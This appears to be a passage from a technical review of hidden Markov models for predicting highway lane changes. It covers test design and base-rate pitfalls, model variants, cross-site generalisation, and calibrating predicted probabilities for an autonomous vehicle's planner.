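| 1.05% (all I-80 scenes) | 11% | 37% |

The columns don't show which model is better, because the roads and the tests differ. The figures in the second column also depend heavily on a few test cases. A false positive rate of 1.7% is about three cases in each test sample of 160, and if the true rate were twice as high, the 37% would drop to 22%.

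Some researchers calculate their measures as if lane changes made up half of all cases. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) calculates precision as TPR / (TPR + FPR), which is the formula above with s set to one half. This is a fair way to compare classifiers, but the paper also describes the result as the probability that a predicted lane change will happen, which is correct only where drivers change lane half the time.

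Researchers can also introduce the assumption of equal shares when they tune a model. In *A Study on a HMM-Based State Machine Approach for Lane Changing Behavior*, David and Söffker (2022) divide each input of their HMM into three ranges and use a genetic algorithm to choose the boundaries. For each manoeuvre, the algorithm minimises the sum of the share of missed cases and the false alarm rate. This gives both rates equal weight, which amounts to treating each manoeuvre as if it were as common as all other driving.

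### A test on unselected driving

For *Predicting Future Lane Changes of Other Highway Vehicles using RNN-based Deep Models*, Patel, Griffin and colleagues (2018) used more than 20 hours of highway driving recorded in Michigan and California by an autonomous Toyota with six laser scanners. They trained separate HMMs for left changes, right changes and no change on equal numbers of examples, then tested them on data in which lane changes were as rare as on the road.

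The HMMs performed very poorly. Averaged over nine combinations of history length and prediction time, their accuracy was 9% and their balanced accuracy was 37%, against the 33% expected from guessing. They predicted a lane change in about 92% of cases where the driver stayed in the lane. In all but one instance, their precision for left and right changes was between 0.6% and 2%. The published figures imply that roughly 2% of the test samples contained a lane change, so the lane-change predictions were correct about as often as random ones would have been.

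The rarity of lane changes explains the low precision but not the low balanced accuracy, which gives each manoeuvre equal weight. These HMMs could hardly tell the manoeuvres apart, and the setup may be part of the reason. Patel and colleagues shifted and rotated every track to start at the same point and heading. This removes the car's position within its lane, and on a curved road it could make ordinary steering look like a drift. Their labels were also strict. For a three-second prediction, a lane change counted only if it came between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds later, so a car that crossed the line after one second was labelled "no change".

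Neural networks trained on the same data did little better. The best had a balanced accuracy of 39% and raised false alarms in about 86% of lane-keeping cases. The test is therefore weak evidence against HMMs in particular, but it suggests that results from carefully cut freeway scenes may not hold on data from a car's own sensors.

### HMM results from recent years

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Driving Intention Recognition Based on Gaussian Mixture-Hidden Markov Model*, also used the US-101 recordings, but kept only cars in the five main lanes. Their HMM uses a car's speed and its position relative to both edges of its lane. It recognised 93.9% of left lane changes and 89.8% of right lane changes, and misclassified 6.7% of lane-keeping samples.

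The paper gives no prediction time. Each lane-change sample runs from the car's first approach to the line until it has settled in the new lane, so the model may have recognised many of the changes only after the car had crossed. In one example, the car starts moving sideways at four seconds and completes the change 2.5 seconds later. The model's output switches to "left" at some point in between, which is much more useful for confirming a lane change than for anticipating one.

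The precision figures that Shen and colleagues report, 95.1% for left changes and 87.1% for right changes, also don't fit their test set. It had 1,604 lane-keeping samples, 168 left changes and 77 right changes. At the stated rates, the model recognised about 227 lane changes and raised about 107 false alarms, so its combined precision can't be much above 68%. The published figures would be roughly right for a test with equal numbers of each manoeuvre, but the paper doesn't mention adjusting for this.

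For ramp merging, Ren and colleagues trained an HMM with Gaussian mixtures on I-80 data to predict whether a vehicle in conflict with a merging one will change lanes to avoid it or stay in its lane. They report an accuracy of over 95%, higher than a support vector machine and a long short-term memory network achieved. They don't give a prediction time or a false positive rate with this figure, so it can't be compared with the 4.4 seconds and 6.9% of the older I-80 study.

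In Wei and colleagues' driving simulator, an HMM identified lane-change intentions with an average accuracy of 90%, 1.5 seconds in advance for left changes and 1.4 seconds for right changes. These times are close to the typical duration of visible sideways movement at Xi'an, as one would expect if the model mostly reacts to the car's own motion.

The results of Kılınç and colleagues show best how accuracy depends on the horizon. In these tests on highD, half the cases were lane changes:

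| Horizon | HMM with Gaussian mixtures | HMM with gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 2 s | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 s | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| 4 s | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| 5 s | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| 6 s | 80.6% | 89.2% |

The high scores at one and two seconds are less impressive than they seem. The comparison also included a rule that predicts a lane change whenever the car's sideways speed passes a fixed value, and this rule was consistently worse than every other method only from three seconds upwards. At shorter horizons, then, the main task is to notice that the car is already moving into the next lane. Longer horizons test anticipation better, and the choice of emission model matters much more there. With Gaussian mixtures, accuracy drops by almost 12 percentage points between four and five seconds.

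### How the design of a test can flatter a model

In the scenes of Zhang and colleagues, as in the Beijing tracks of Liu and colleagues, every lane change ends exactly when the car crosses the line, and the last part of such a scene is the easiest to recognise. The lane-keeping scenes on the US freeways stop just as the target vehicle draws level with a car in the next lane and has no room to move over. This should also be easy to classify for a model that receives the neighbours' distances.

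A fairer test picks the moment without reference to the ending, or fixes the prediction time and reports separate error rates for each time. Kılınç and colleagues draw random moments. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) also do this in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, giving their model one second of movement that ends between zero and four seconds before the crossing.

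The freeway test also gives the model the start of each scene. The calculation starts at the first frame, when the target vehicle acquires a new set of neighbours, and runs for six to eight seconds on average. This is a milder problem, since an autonomous vehicle can detect when the neighbours change. But a driver's intention can carry over from one set of neighbours to the next, and restarting the calculation discards the earlier evidence of it. The test also leaves out scenes shorter than two seconds, so it doesn't include drivers who dart into a gap within two seconds of its opening, whom an autonomous vehicle particularly needs to anticipate.

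Researchers can also test the model by running it continuously along whole tracks, as a vehicle would have to. Kılınç and colleagues define measures for this, counting a lane-keeping track as a false alarm if the predicted probability of a lane change exceeds the threshold in even one frame. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of lane-keeping tracks are false alarms. This is much stricter than checking one moment per track. If a model has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent moments, 9.6% of tracks will have at least one false alarm.

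The lead time for each real lane change is measured in two ways. The "first-touch" lead starts when the probability first exceeds the threshold, even if it drops again. The "sustained" lead starts when the probability exceeds the threshold and stays above it until the crossing. The share of lane changes with at least a given lead shows how often the vehicle would recognise them early enough to act.

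By the sustained measure, the HMM with gradient boosting detected more lane changes than gradient boosting alone for required lead times of up to about three seconds. By the first-touch measure, the two did about equally well at short lead times, and both detected few lane changes at long ones.

Predictions need to be steady because, as *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) points out, a car's controller usually reacts to the first prediction, and a prediction that comes and goes makes the car stop and start. That paper counts missed lane changes and delays per event instead of per frame. It also measures lead time to the start of the manoeuvre instead of the line crossing, so one second of warning by its measure could be more than two seconds by the freeway study's.

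Another problem is the way researchers divide their recordings into training and test data. Zhang and colleagues divided their scenes at random. One driver can produce several scenes, so the same driver may appear in both sets. Shen and colleagues also chose 70% of their samples at random for training. Amsalu and colleagues went furthest in their intersection study, splitting single turns between training and test data.

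Kılınç and colleagues split highD by vehicle track, so no track appears in both the training and test sets. However, the test cars still drove on the same stretches of road as the training cars, often within minutes of them. A stricter test would hold out entire recordings or sites, for example by training on NGSIM's I-80 data and testing on its US-101 data.

### Other roads and other countries

De Cristofaro and colleagues tested how well a model trained on drivers in one place predicts drivers in another. They used drone recordings from seven sites on German highways and five in Hong Kong, and trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping. Accuracy was 85.4% when the training and test data came from the same collection and 71.9% when they came from different ones. Half the samples were lane keeping, so always predicting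 lane keeping would score 50%. The model's advantage over that baseline therefore shrank by more than a third when it was tested on the other collection.

The researchers had already removed some obvious differences by mirroring the Hong Kong data, because drivers there keep to the left, and by leaving out sharper curves and vehicles on ramps. The remaining gap probably reflects how people drive and how dense the traffic is, although the sites also differ in other ways. Training on data from both places gave accuracies of up to 86.8%, so De Cristofaro and colleagues found no sign that a shared model has to do worse than a local one.

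Studies that predict trajectories instead of manoeuvres also find larger errors when a model is tested on data from a different place. *MAVEN-T* (2026) reports that the average position error of its model rose by 21.9% when it was trained on highD and tested on NGSIM, and cites a rise of 27.4% for an earlier model. In *Beyond Features* (2025), a model trained around Sunnyvale in California did much worse in Stuttgart. But even in Sunnyvale it did worse than the model trained in Stuttgart, which had more training data. A shortage of training data can therefore explain some of the apparent difference between countries.

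None of these experiments used an HMM. An HMM has far fewer parameters than a neural network, so it might be less prone to learning the quirks of one site. But its transition matrix includes the local rate of lane changes, which engineers would have to re-estimate for a road where drivers change lanes more or less often.

The two most popular datasets, NGSIM and highD, cover a narrow range of conditions. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) criticises NGSIM for its short recordings, small number of road segments, noisy measurements and regional driving habits. It considers highD more precise, but notes that the data come from a few sites near Cologne and include so many lorries that models may not work well for smaller vehicles.

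The highD recordings were all made on sunny days, and each site is only about 420 metres long. A car at 120 km/h crosses a site in 12.6 seconds, and a six-second prediction horizon leaves almost half of that time unlabelled. The data also can't distinguish a driver who has spent a minute stuck behind a lorry from one who has just caught up with it.

Recordings like these are enough to compare two models under the same conditions and to show that a car's movements reveal a lane change some seconds ahead on a straight, dry motorway. They can't show how often a model would be wrong in rain, in darkness, at roadworks or on a winding road with worn markings. A model that fails on highD will probably fail in those conditions too, but a good score on highD is much weaker evidence that it will work in them. The easiest remedy may be to record some local traffic before deployment. In *Beyond Features*,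 adding the smaller Sunnyvale set to the training data improved the predictions even in Stuttgart.

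## Where real driving breaks the model's assumptions, and the variants that respond

Some of an HMM's errors come from the form of the model, so more training data from local roads would not remove them. An ordinary HMM gives a driver the same chance of ending a manoeuvre in every time step, treats every frame as independent evidence and follows one vehicle at a time. Researchers have built variants that relax each of these simplifications, but they have less often tested whether the variants better predict what another driver will do.

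### How long a lane change lasts

Suppose that lane changes last five seconds on average and that the recording has 25 frames per second. An average lane change then takes 125 frames, so the chance of staying in "change" from one frame to the next is 124/125, or 0.992. The probability that a lane change lasts exactly d frames is

P(D = d) = 0.992ᵈ⁻¹ × 0.008

The model's lane-change durations follow a geometric distribution, so each additional frame makes a duration less likely. The most likely duration is a single frame, or 0.04 seconds, with a probability of 0.8%. A duration of exactly 125 frames, or five seconds, has a probability of only 0.3%. Under the model, 18% of lane changes end within one second and 13% take more than ten. At Xi'an, the shortest complete lane change took 1.6 seconds. If lane changes there also averaged five seconds, the model would predict that about 27% of them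 take less than 1.6 seconds.

Labels with a fixed horizon fit the geometric distribution even worse. With a four-second horizon, the label "left" lasts about 100 frames before every left lane change, if the recording starts early enough. The true durations are all the same, but the model spreads them from one frame to more than 20 seconds.

The model therefore allows a lane change that begins and ends within a tenth of a second, and noisy measurements can lead it to infer one. It also doesn't represent how far a manoeuvre has progressed.

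A hidden semi-Markov model replaces the fixed chance of leaving with an explicit distribution of durations for each state. When the driver enters a state, the model draws a duration from that distribution. Once the time is up, the transition matrix selects a different state. The ordinary HMM is the special case in which all the durations are geometric, as *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) points out. Suppose instead that a lane change is equally likely to take any time between three and seven seconds, which also averages five. The chance that it ends within the next second is then:

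| Time since the lane change began | Ordinary HMM | Semi-Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 18% | 0% |
| 3 s | 18% | 25% |
| 5 s | 18% | 50% |
| 6 s | 18% | 100% |

The semi-Markov model needn't have more parameters than an ordinary hidden Markov model. With three states and a one-parameter duration distribution for each, such as the Poisson, it needs three numbers for the durations and three for the choice of the next state. An ordinary three-state transition matrix also has six free numbers. The semi-Markov calculation is longer because it has to cover every moment at which the present manoeuvre could have begun. With durations of up to seven seconds, there are 175 such moments for each state, which is still a small task for a computer.

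Engineers can get much of the benefit from an ordinary HMM by dividing the manoeuvre into successive phases. With five phases averaging one second each, the most likely duration is about four seconds, and the chance that the lane change ends within one second falls from 18% to 0.3%. Models with a separate HMM for each manoeuvre often have such phases already.

*Driving Style Analysis Using Primitive Driving Patterns With Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches* (Wang, Xi and Zhao, 2017) compared three models on recordings of 18 drivers in Michigan following another car. The models divided the recordings into patterns such as closing in and falling behind. The share of patterns lasting less than a second was 4.4% with a standard hidden Markov model, 2.2% with a "sticky" model, which raises the chance of staying in each state, and 0.65% with a semi-Markov model.

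Drivers rarely change what they are doing several times a second, so finding fewer very short patterns is plausibly an improvement. But a model with its own distribution of durations will find fewer of them largely because of how it is built, and the researchers had no correct segmentation to compare with. On new data, the semi-Markov model scored only slightly better than the sticky one. The experiment also tested how the models divide up recordings, not whether they can predict a manoeuvre.

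Modeling durations probably improves prediction only slightly for a vehicle with a clear view, because the measurements soon outweigh the transition probabilities. It should help more when the view is interrupted. An ordinary HMM's last estimate then fades at a constant rate, whereas a semi-Markov model can account for the fact that a lane change that began five seconds ago is probably almost over.

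### Frames that repeat one another

A car's sideways speed can hardly change in the 0.04 seconds between frames, so each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. An HMM multiplies the frames' likelihoods as if the frames were independent. If each frame favours a lane change by 1.2 to 1, the 25 frames in one second together favour it by 1.2²⁵, or about 95 to 1. If those frames were exact copies, the combined evidence should be only 1.2 to 1. In that case, starting from a 5% probability of a lane change and leaving out the transitions, the model would give a probability of 83% when the right answer was 6%.

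Real frames lie between these extremes. Suppose that the correlation between one frame and the next is φ, and that it fades by the same factor with each further frame. Then n frames contain as much information about the average sideways speed as

1 + (n − 1) × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.95, 25 frames are worth about 1.6 independent frames. The odds rise by a factor of 1.2¹·⁶, or 1.3, and the probability of a lane change should be about 7%.

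The double counting makes the model overconfident, but it needn't make it much less accurate, because repeating the same evidence usually raises the probability of the manoeuvre that is already most likely. This may be why Kılınç and colleagues lost so little accuracy with an unlimited filter window. Their usual window of 0.4 seconds limits the double counting to eleven frames, which in this example would multiply the odds by 7.4 instead of 95.

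An autoregressive HMM makes each measurement depend on the previous one as well as on the state, so the emission model becomes P(Oₜ | Iₜ, Oₜ₋₁). In a simple version, each state predicts the next sideways speed from the last. Only the difference from that prediction counts as evidence. If a car was drifting at 0.3 m/s one frame ago, another reading of 0.3 m/s is likely whether or not the driver is changing lane, so the estimated probability of a lane change hardly moves. A reading of 0.4 m/s is more informative because it shows that the car is speeding up towards the line.

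The review of HMM methods by Deng and Söffker includes results for predicting how hard a driver will brake. The average error in brake pressure was 0.5 to 0.8 megapascals for a model without autoregression, 0.1 to 0.5 for an autoregressive HMM, and 0.1 to 0.2 for an autoregressive version that also estimates the number of states from the data. These results are weak evidence about intentions, though, because brake pressure changes smoothly. A model that receives the last value has a large advantage in predicting the next, even if it has learned nothing about what the driver wants.

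A simpler remedy is to take fewer measurements. In their study of drivers' head movements, Jain and colleagues combined 20 video frames into one measurement every 0.8 seconds. With a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.95, readings 20 frames apart would have a correlation of only 0.36. The drawback is that the model may have to wait most of a second before it can use a new movement. Engineers can also keep every frame but raise its likelihood to a power below one. In the example, a power of about 0.065 would make 25 frames count as 1.6.

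### Transitions that ignore the traffic

An ordinary HMM assigns the same probability of switching from "keep" to "change" to a driver on an empty road as to one stuck behind a lorry with a free lane alongside. Surrounding vehicles can affect the estimate only through the emission model, as in the blocked-lane example.

In an input-output HMM, the transition probabilities depend on the traffic. If Xₜ is a list of traffic measurements at step t, the version that Jain and colleagues use sets

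P(Iₜ = j | Iₜ₋₁ = i, Xₜ) = exp(wᵢⱼ · Xₜ) / Σₗ exp(wᵢₗ · Xₜ)

Each possible transition has its own list of weights, w, one for each traffic measurement. The exponentials keep every term positive, and the division makes the transition probabilities out of each state add up to 1.

Return to the two-state example, with "change" at a probability of 0.05 just before the car drifts once. Suppose that the weights give the following chances of switching from "keep" to "change", while everything else stays the same:

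| Traffic | Chance of switching in one step | Probability of "change" after one drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 32% |
| Slow vehicle ahead, next lane free | 9% | 51% |
| Next lane blocked | 0.1% | 25% |

The same drift is now stronger or weaker evidence of a planned lane change, depending on whether the driver has a reason to change lane and room to do it. The probability that the driver intends to change lane is still 25% when the target lane is blocked, because the driver may have formed the intention earlier. A fuller model would also raise the probability that the driver gives up that intention when the lane is blocked.

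This design avoids the difficulty that Gaussian mixtures had with neighbouring vehicles because it takes the traffic as given and needn't describe how gaps and speeds vary together. With three intentions, twelve neighbour measurements and a constant, the transitions have 78 free weights in total. Adding the same twelve measurements to the Gaussian mixtures required 414 extra parameters for each intention. Estimating 78 weights still requires many recorded lane changes.

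In 2015, Jain and colleagues combined input-dependent transitions with autoregression. Their inputs were the speed, lane and map data described earlier. These affected the hidden state, and the driver's head movements depended on both that state and the previous head movements. They trained one such model for each manoeuvre. Every 0.8 seconds, the system compared how well the models fit the last five seconds of data, and it predicted a manoeuvre if its probability exceeded a threshold.

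The table shows the results when the system had to distinguish between left and right lane changes, left and right turns, and straight driving. The warning time is measured up to the start of the manoeuvre, not to when the car crosses the lane line.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms in straight driving | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | 67.8% | 67.7% | 40.7% | 3.7 s |
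| Input-output HMM | 74.2% | 71.2% | 40.0% | 3.8 s |
| Autoregressive input-output HMM | 77.4% | 71.2% | 30.7% | 3.5 s |

Making the transitions depend on the inputs raised precision by about six percentage points but hardly affected false alarms. Adding autoregression raised precision from 74.2% to 77.4% and cut false alarms by nine points, as one would expect if it prevents the model from counting one head turn several times. The standard errors are mostly about two to three points, so the fall in false alarms is better established than this second rise in precision.

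When the system only had to recognise lane changes, the inputs made almost no difference. Precision rose from 80.9% to 81.6%, and recall stayed at 79.6%. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from distinguishing turns from lane changes, which a map helps with. None of the inputs described another vehicle, so the experiment doesn't show whether transitions that depend on gaps and speeds would help.

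A follow-up from the same project, *Brain4Cars* (2016), still describes the autoregressive input-output HMM but moves on to a deep-learning architecture.

### Two drivers and one gap

An autonomous vehicle in the middle lane of a three-lane road might approach a gap with a car on either side. Suppose it runs a separate HMM for each car, and each gives a 60% probability that the car will move into the gap. If the two decisions were independent, both cars would move in 36% of the time. But one driver usually sees the other and holds back, so this should be rare. The HMMs can't represent that because neither includes the other driver's intention.

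A coupled HMM links the two chains. The next state of driver A depends on the present states of both A and B, and the same is true of B:

P(Iₜᴬ | Iₜ₋₁ᴬ, Iₜ₋₁ᴮ) and P(Iₜᴮ | Iₜ₋₁ᴬ, Iₜ₋₁ᴮ)

If A has started to change lane, B's chance of doing so can fall at the next step. The autonomous vehicle then has to keep a probability for every combination of intentions, and the number of combinations is the number of states raised to the power of the number of vehicles:

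| Vehicles | Joint states with three intentions each | Entries in the joint transition matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 5 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 387 million |

The last row is the target vehicle with all eight of its neighbours. No set of recordings contains enough lane changes to estimate 387 million probabilities, although a fast processor could perform that many multiplications 25 times a second. Engineers can reduce the number of probabilities to 729, in 81 tables of nine entries each, by assuming that drivers influence one another only in pairs. An exact calculation still has to track all 19,683 joint states, so it would make sense to couple only the two or three vehicles that could compete for the same space.

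A factorial HMM also has several chains, but they evolve independently and together determine the measurements. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (Zhang, Wu and Sun, 2025) uses one chain for the driver's behavior, such as accelerating aggressively or following steadily, and another for the traffic, such as free flow or congestion. Each combination has its own parameters for a formula that predicts acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. The model can therefore distinguish a driver who is usually aggressive from a relaxed driver in difficult traffic.

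With four kinds of behaviour and three kinds of traffic, there are twelve joint states, but keeping the chains independent reduces the number of free transition parameters from 132 to 18. Zhang, Wu and Sun fitted the model to highD and found patterns they could interpret. However, the model describes how one driver follows another car, and its second chain represents traffic in general, not a particular driver's intentions.

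Another way to keep the number of states small is to let each state describe the whole group of vehicles. In *Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022), each hidden state represents a pattern of interaction among the vehicles involved in a lane change, so the number of states needn't grow with the number of vehicles. The paper uses the Viterbi algorithm to divide lane changes into these states and measures how long each state lasts. This helps explain how lane changes unfold, but an autonomous vehicle would still have to work out which driver is about to move.

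Deng and Söffker list interaction between several vehicles as an important topic for autonomous driving and leave it to future work. The evidence for variants that model this interaction is weaker than the evidence for autoregression, because models with and without autoregression have at least been compared directly.

### A manoeuvre outside the list

According to Deng and Söffker, leaving a state undefined in training makes the whole model "incomplete and incorrect". This is because the update rule divides by the sum over the listed states, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the states fits.

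Suppose a driver on a highway pulls onto the hard shoulder, and the model's only maneuvers are "keep", "left" and "right". The likelihoods of the measurements might be 10⁻⁹ for "keep", 10⁻¹² for "left" and 10⁻⁷ for "right". If the three were equally probable beforehand, the model now gives "right" a probability of 99%. That may be harmless if the plan must keep a lane to the right clear. It would be worse if the plan assumed the car would continue at highway speed after a normal lane change.

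The sum of the states' unnormalised probabilities is tiny when no state fits the measurements, so it can serve as a useful warning. Engineers could also add a state called "other" with a very broad distribution of measurements, which would gain probability whenever the named manoeuvres fitted the movement badly. Both methods need an emission model that gives real likelihoods, such as a Gaussian mixture, rather than a classifier whose outputs have been converted.

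Nonparametric HMMs do not fix the number of states in advance. The usual kind places a hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP) on the rows of the transition matrix. An HDP is a probability distribution over an unlimited number of states. In a simple Dirichlet process, the chance that the next draw is a new state is α / (n + α), where n is the number of draws so far and α is a setting. With α = 1, the chance is 1% after 99 draws. If the draw is not a new state, it repeats an earlier one, and states that have occurred more often are more likely to be repeated. The hierarchical part makes all the rows share the same set of states.

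An HDP-HMM can find kinds of behaviour in its training data that nobody listed in advance. It doesn't add a state for new behaviour on the road unless engineers refit it. Its states also have no names, so someone has to look at each one and decide whether it corresponds to a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

These models also tend to find too many states. Aguirre, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Identification of Driving Maneuver Patterns using a Robust Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, fitted a semi-Markov HDP model to synthetic sequences with three states and 30 change points. On average, it found 15 false change points. Adding a step that merges similar states during fitting reduced that number to 1.5, while the number of real change points missed rose only from 1.0 to 1.3. On a recording of a real trip, merging reduced 17 states to 9.

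Merging two states requires a threshold for how similar they must be, which Aguirre and colleagues set to 1.5 for the simulation and 0.5 for the real trip. They say the choice may need further study. The engineer no longer sets the number of states directly, but the threshold strongly affects it.

A hierarchical HMM organises the list of manoeuvres into levels. Each top-level state, such as "change left", contains its own HMM with states such as "approach the line" and "settle in the new lane". Only the lowest-level states produce measurements. This structure lets a new manoeuvre share movements with an old one, but somebody still has to define the new manoeuvre.

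Deng and Söffker describe a project by Taniguchi and colleagues that combines the two ideas. An HDP-HMM divides steering, brake and accelerator readings into short segments called "driving letters". A language model then groups these into "driving words" such as turning right. The average prediction time was 17 seconds in one experiment and 8.9 seconds in the other, far longer than the warnings available for lane changes. But these forecasts use the car's own controls to predict how a sequence of learned segments will continue, so they don't show that an outside observer could identify a lane change 17 seconds ahead.

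### Drivers who wander and drivers who don't

A single set of probabilities for everybody describes an average driver. In the two-state example, lane-keeping drivers drift in 10% of steps. For a driver who wanders within the lane and drifts in 30% of steps, each drift should favour "change" by a factor of only 2.3 (0.7 against 0.3), not seven. Starting from a 5% probability of "change" and ignoring transitions, three drifts raise the average model's estimate to 95%, while the correct figure for this driver is 40%.

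Researchers have responded by training separate HMMs for different kinds of driver. In one design that Deng and Söffker review, a support vector machine first classifies the driver as drowsy or alert, and the system then uses the HMM trained for that state. If the support vector machine misclassifies the driver, the system uses the wrong HMM.

In *Improved driving behaviors prediction based on Fuzzy Logic-Hidden Markov Model (FL-HMM)* (2018), Deng and Söffker split the data by situation. They reasoned that drivers change lanes more slowly when the road ahead is clear. Their system uses the distance to the vehicle in front and the time to collision with it to classify each scene as very safe, safe or dangerous, and has a separate HMM for each class. Another HMM uses the indicator, steering wheel and pedals, and the system takes a weighted average of its prediction and the one from the HMM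 for that class.

Seven people each drove a simulator for about 40 minutes to provide training data, then for another ten minutes to test the system. With parameters set for each driver, the system detected 82% of manoeuvres and had a lower false alarm rate than a general HMM, a neural network and a support vector machine. In the one test drive for which the paper gives times, it predicted lane changes an average of 3.9 seconds before the car entered the new lane.

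It isn't clear how much of this comes from separating the scenes, because a genetic algorithm also tuned the system's many thresholds to reduce its errors, while the general HMM used parameters from earlier work. The study had only seven drivers, and it used steering and pedal readings that a vehicle alongside would not have.

Some researchers fit a model to a single driver. *A Learning-Based Approach for Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2017) does this with an HMM whose states are the bell curves of a Gaussian mixture, to predict whether the driver will leave the lane. Deng and Söffker cite another study in which personal models always predicted acceleration better than an average model. Personal models are harder to fit for the drivers near an autonomous vehicle, because it usually observes each of them for less than a minute, while a car can collect months of data on its own driver.

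An autonomous vehicle could still learn something about a driver during a brief encounter by running several HMMs side by side, one for each driving style, and weighting them by how well they fit the driver's movements so far. The forward algorithm already computes the likelihoods this requires. If a car has kept its lane for ten steps but drifted in three of them, those movements are 4.6 times as likely under the model for wandering drivers as under the average model. The vehicle would then treat the next drift as less alarming. For a driver seen for only two or three steps, the prediction would be roughly the average one, which is reasonable when so little is known.

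### Added complexity and offline training

Deng and Söffker conclude that extending HMMs or combining them with other methods often improves performance but adds complexity and computation. Settings that suit one driver may not suit another. They also object that all the approaches they review can only be trained offline, on past recordings, so the models can't adapt to new problems on the road.

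Finding enough data seems to be a bigger problem for these variants than computing time during the drive. The autoregressive input-output model of Jain and colleagues took less than 3.6 milliseconds per prediction on a processor of its day, but any parameters a variant adds have to be estimated from the same rare lane changes.

The objection about offline training is weaker than it was in 2021, at least for simple models. Kılınç and colleagues trained their HMM on a laptop in 0.4 seconds with Gaussian mixtures and 1.6 seconds with gradient boosting. They suggest that a vehicle could therefore retrain during use. Variants can take much longer. The merging model of Aguirre and colleagues needed an average of almost 1,000 rounds of random sampling to settle on a short simulated sequence.

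A vehicle could also collect labels as it drives. If the model predicts four seconds ahead, the vehicle can wait four seconds, see whether a car changed lane, and label the earlier moment. But if only one scene in a hundred contains a lane change, examples of lane changes would accumulate slowly, and a few unusual drivers could distort the estimates. The developer would also need a way to test each updated model before the vehicle relied on it in traffic.

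## From a predicted intention to a driving decision

The planner, the software that chooses an autonomous vehicle's speed and path, needs the probability of each manoeuvre, not just the most likely one. A 10% chance that the car alongside will cut in can justify slowing down, even though the car is nine times as likely to keep its lane, because an unexpected cut-in is far worse than a little lost time.

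Suppose the planner can hold its speed, ease off the accelerator or brake firmly, with these costs in arbitrary units:

| Action | Cost if the car cuts in | Cost if it keeps its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 100 | 0 |
| Ease off | 20 | 2 |
| Brake firmly | 5 | 15 |

The penalty of 100 for holding speed when a car cuts in reflects the risk of a collision. The penalty of 15 for braking firmly when no car cuts in reflects discomfort, delay and the risk of being hit from behind. If p is the probability of a cut-in, the expected penalty is 100p for holding speed, 2 + 18p for easing off and 15 − 10p for firm braking. Holding speed has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 2.4%, easing off when p is between 2.4% and 46%, and firm braking when p is above 46%.

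An overconfident model gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. This can lead the planner to brake too hard or not to react at all:

| Stated probability | True frequency | Action chosen | Its real expected cost | Best action | Its expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Brake firmly | 12.0 | Ease off | 7.4 |
| 1% | 10% | Hold speed | 10.0 | Ease off | 3.8 |

An error in the predicted probability matters only if it changes the planner's decision. If the model gives 90% when the right figure is 60%, the planner still brakes firmly. But the difference between 1% and 5% changes what it does, so a planner that weighs outcomes this way needs its small probabilities to be accurate.

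### Checking and correcting the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens: of all the cases to which it gives a 30% chance of a lane change, 30% should end in one. Kılınç and colleagues measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into ten equally wide bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. For each bin they take the difference between the average stated probability and the observed share of lane changes. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

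ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ / N) × |average stated probabilityᵦ − observed frequencyᵦ|

An ECE of 0.1 means that the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average.

To reduce the error, the researchers tried isotonic regression, which uses a separate set of recordings to learn what each stated probability is really worth. It fits a step function that never decreases and has the smallest possible squared error. Where the observed frequency falls although the stated probability rises, the procedure merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their common average. Here is a made-up example with four groups of equal size:

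| Stated probability | Observed frequency | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 25% | 30% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of the original probabilities is 0.15. After the correction it is zero, because the two middle groups now share a stated probability of 30%, and 30% of their combined cases end in a lane change. A fair test would use data that played no part in the correction.

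Kılınç and colleagues compared isotonic regression with two alternatives at a four-second horizon. The first, beta calibration, fits a smooth three-parameter curve. The second, the Venn–ABERS method, fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case were a lane change and once as if it were not, so it gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

| Correction | ECE, Gaussian mixture | Balanced accuracy | ECE, gradient boosting | Balanced accuracy |
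|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 89.8% | 0.056 | 94.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.036 | 89.4% | 0.022 | 95.0% |
| Beta calibration | 0.054 | 89.2% | 0.031 | 94.9% |
| Venn–ABERS | 0.041 | 89.4% | 0.034 | 95.2% |

Isotonic regression worked best for both emission models, cutting the error by about 60%. Accuracy changed by two to four cases in a test sample of about 480, probably by chance. The Venn–ABERS ranges were about three percentage points wide on average, and a cautious planner could use the upper end.

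A low average error can hide a large error in one part of the probability scale. When the uncorrected gradient boosting model gave a probability between 20% and 40%, lane changes happened considerably more often than that. The ten bins are also too coarse for the planner in the example. Its threshold of 2.4% lies inside the lowest bin, where a model could mix up 1% and 5% without changing the ECE.

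A bigger problem is that lane changes made up two thirds of the test cases. A probability of 90% that is correct for this mix is far too high for ordinary traffic. It equals odds of 9 to 1, which include the test's odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a lane change, so the evidence from the car's movements multiplies the odds by only 4.5. If one case in a hundred is a lane change, as in the US freeway scenes, the odds become 4.5 to 99, or a probability of 4.3%. At that probability, the planner should ease off rather than brake firmly.

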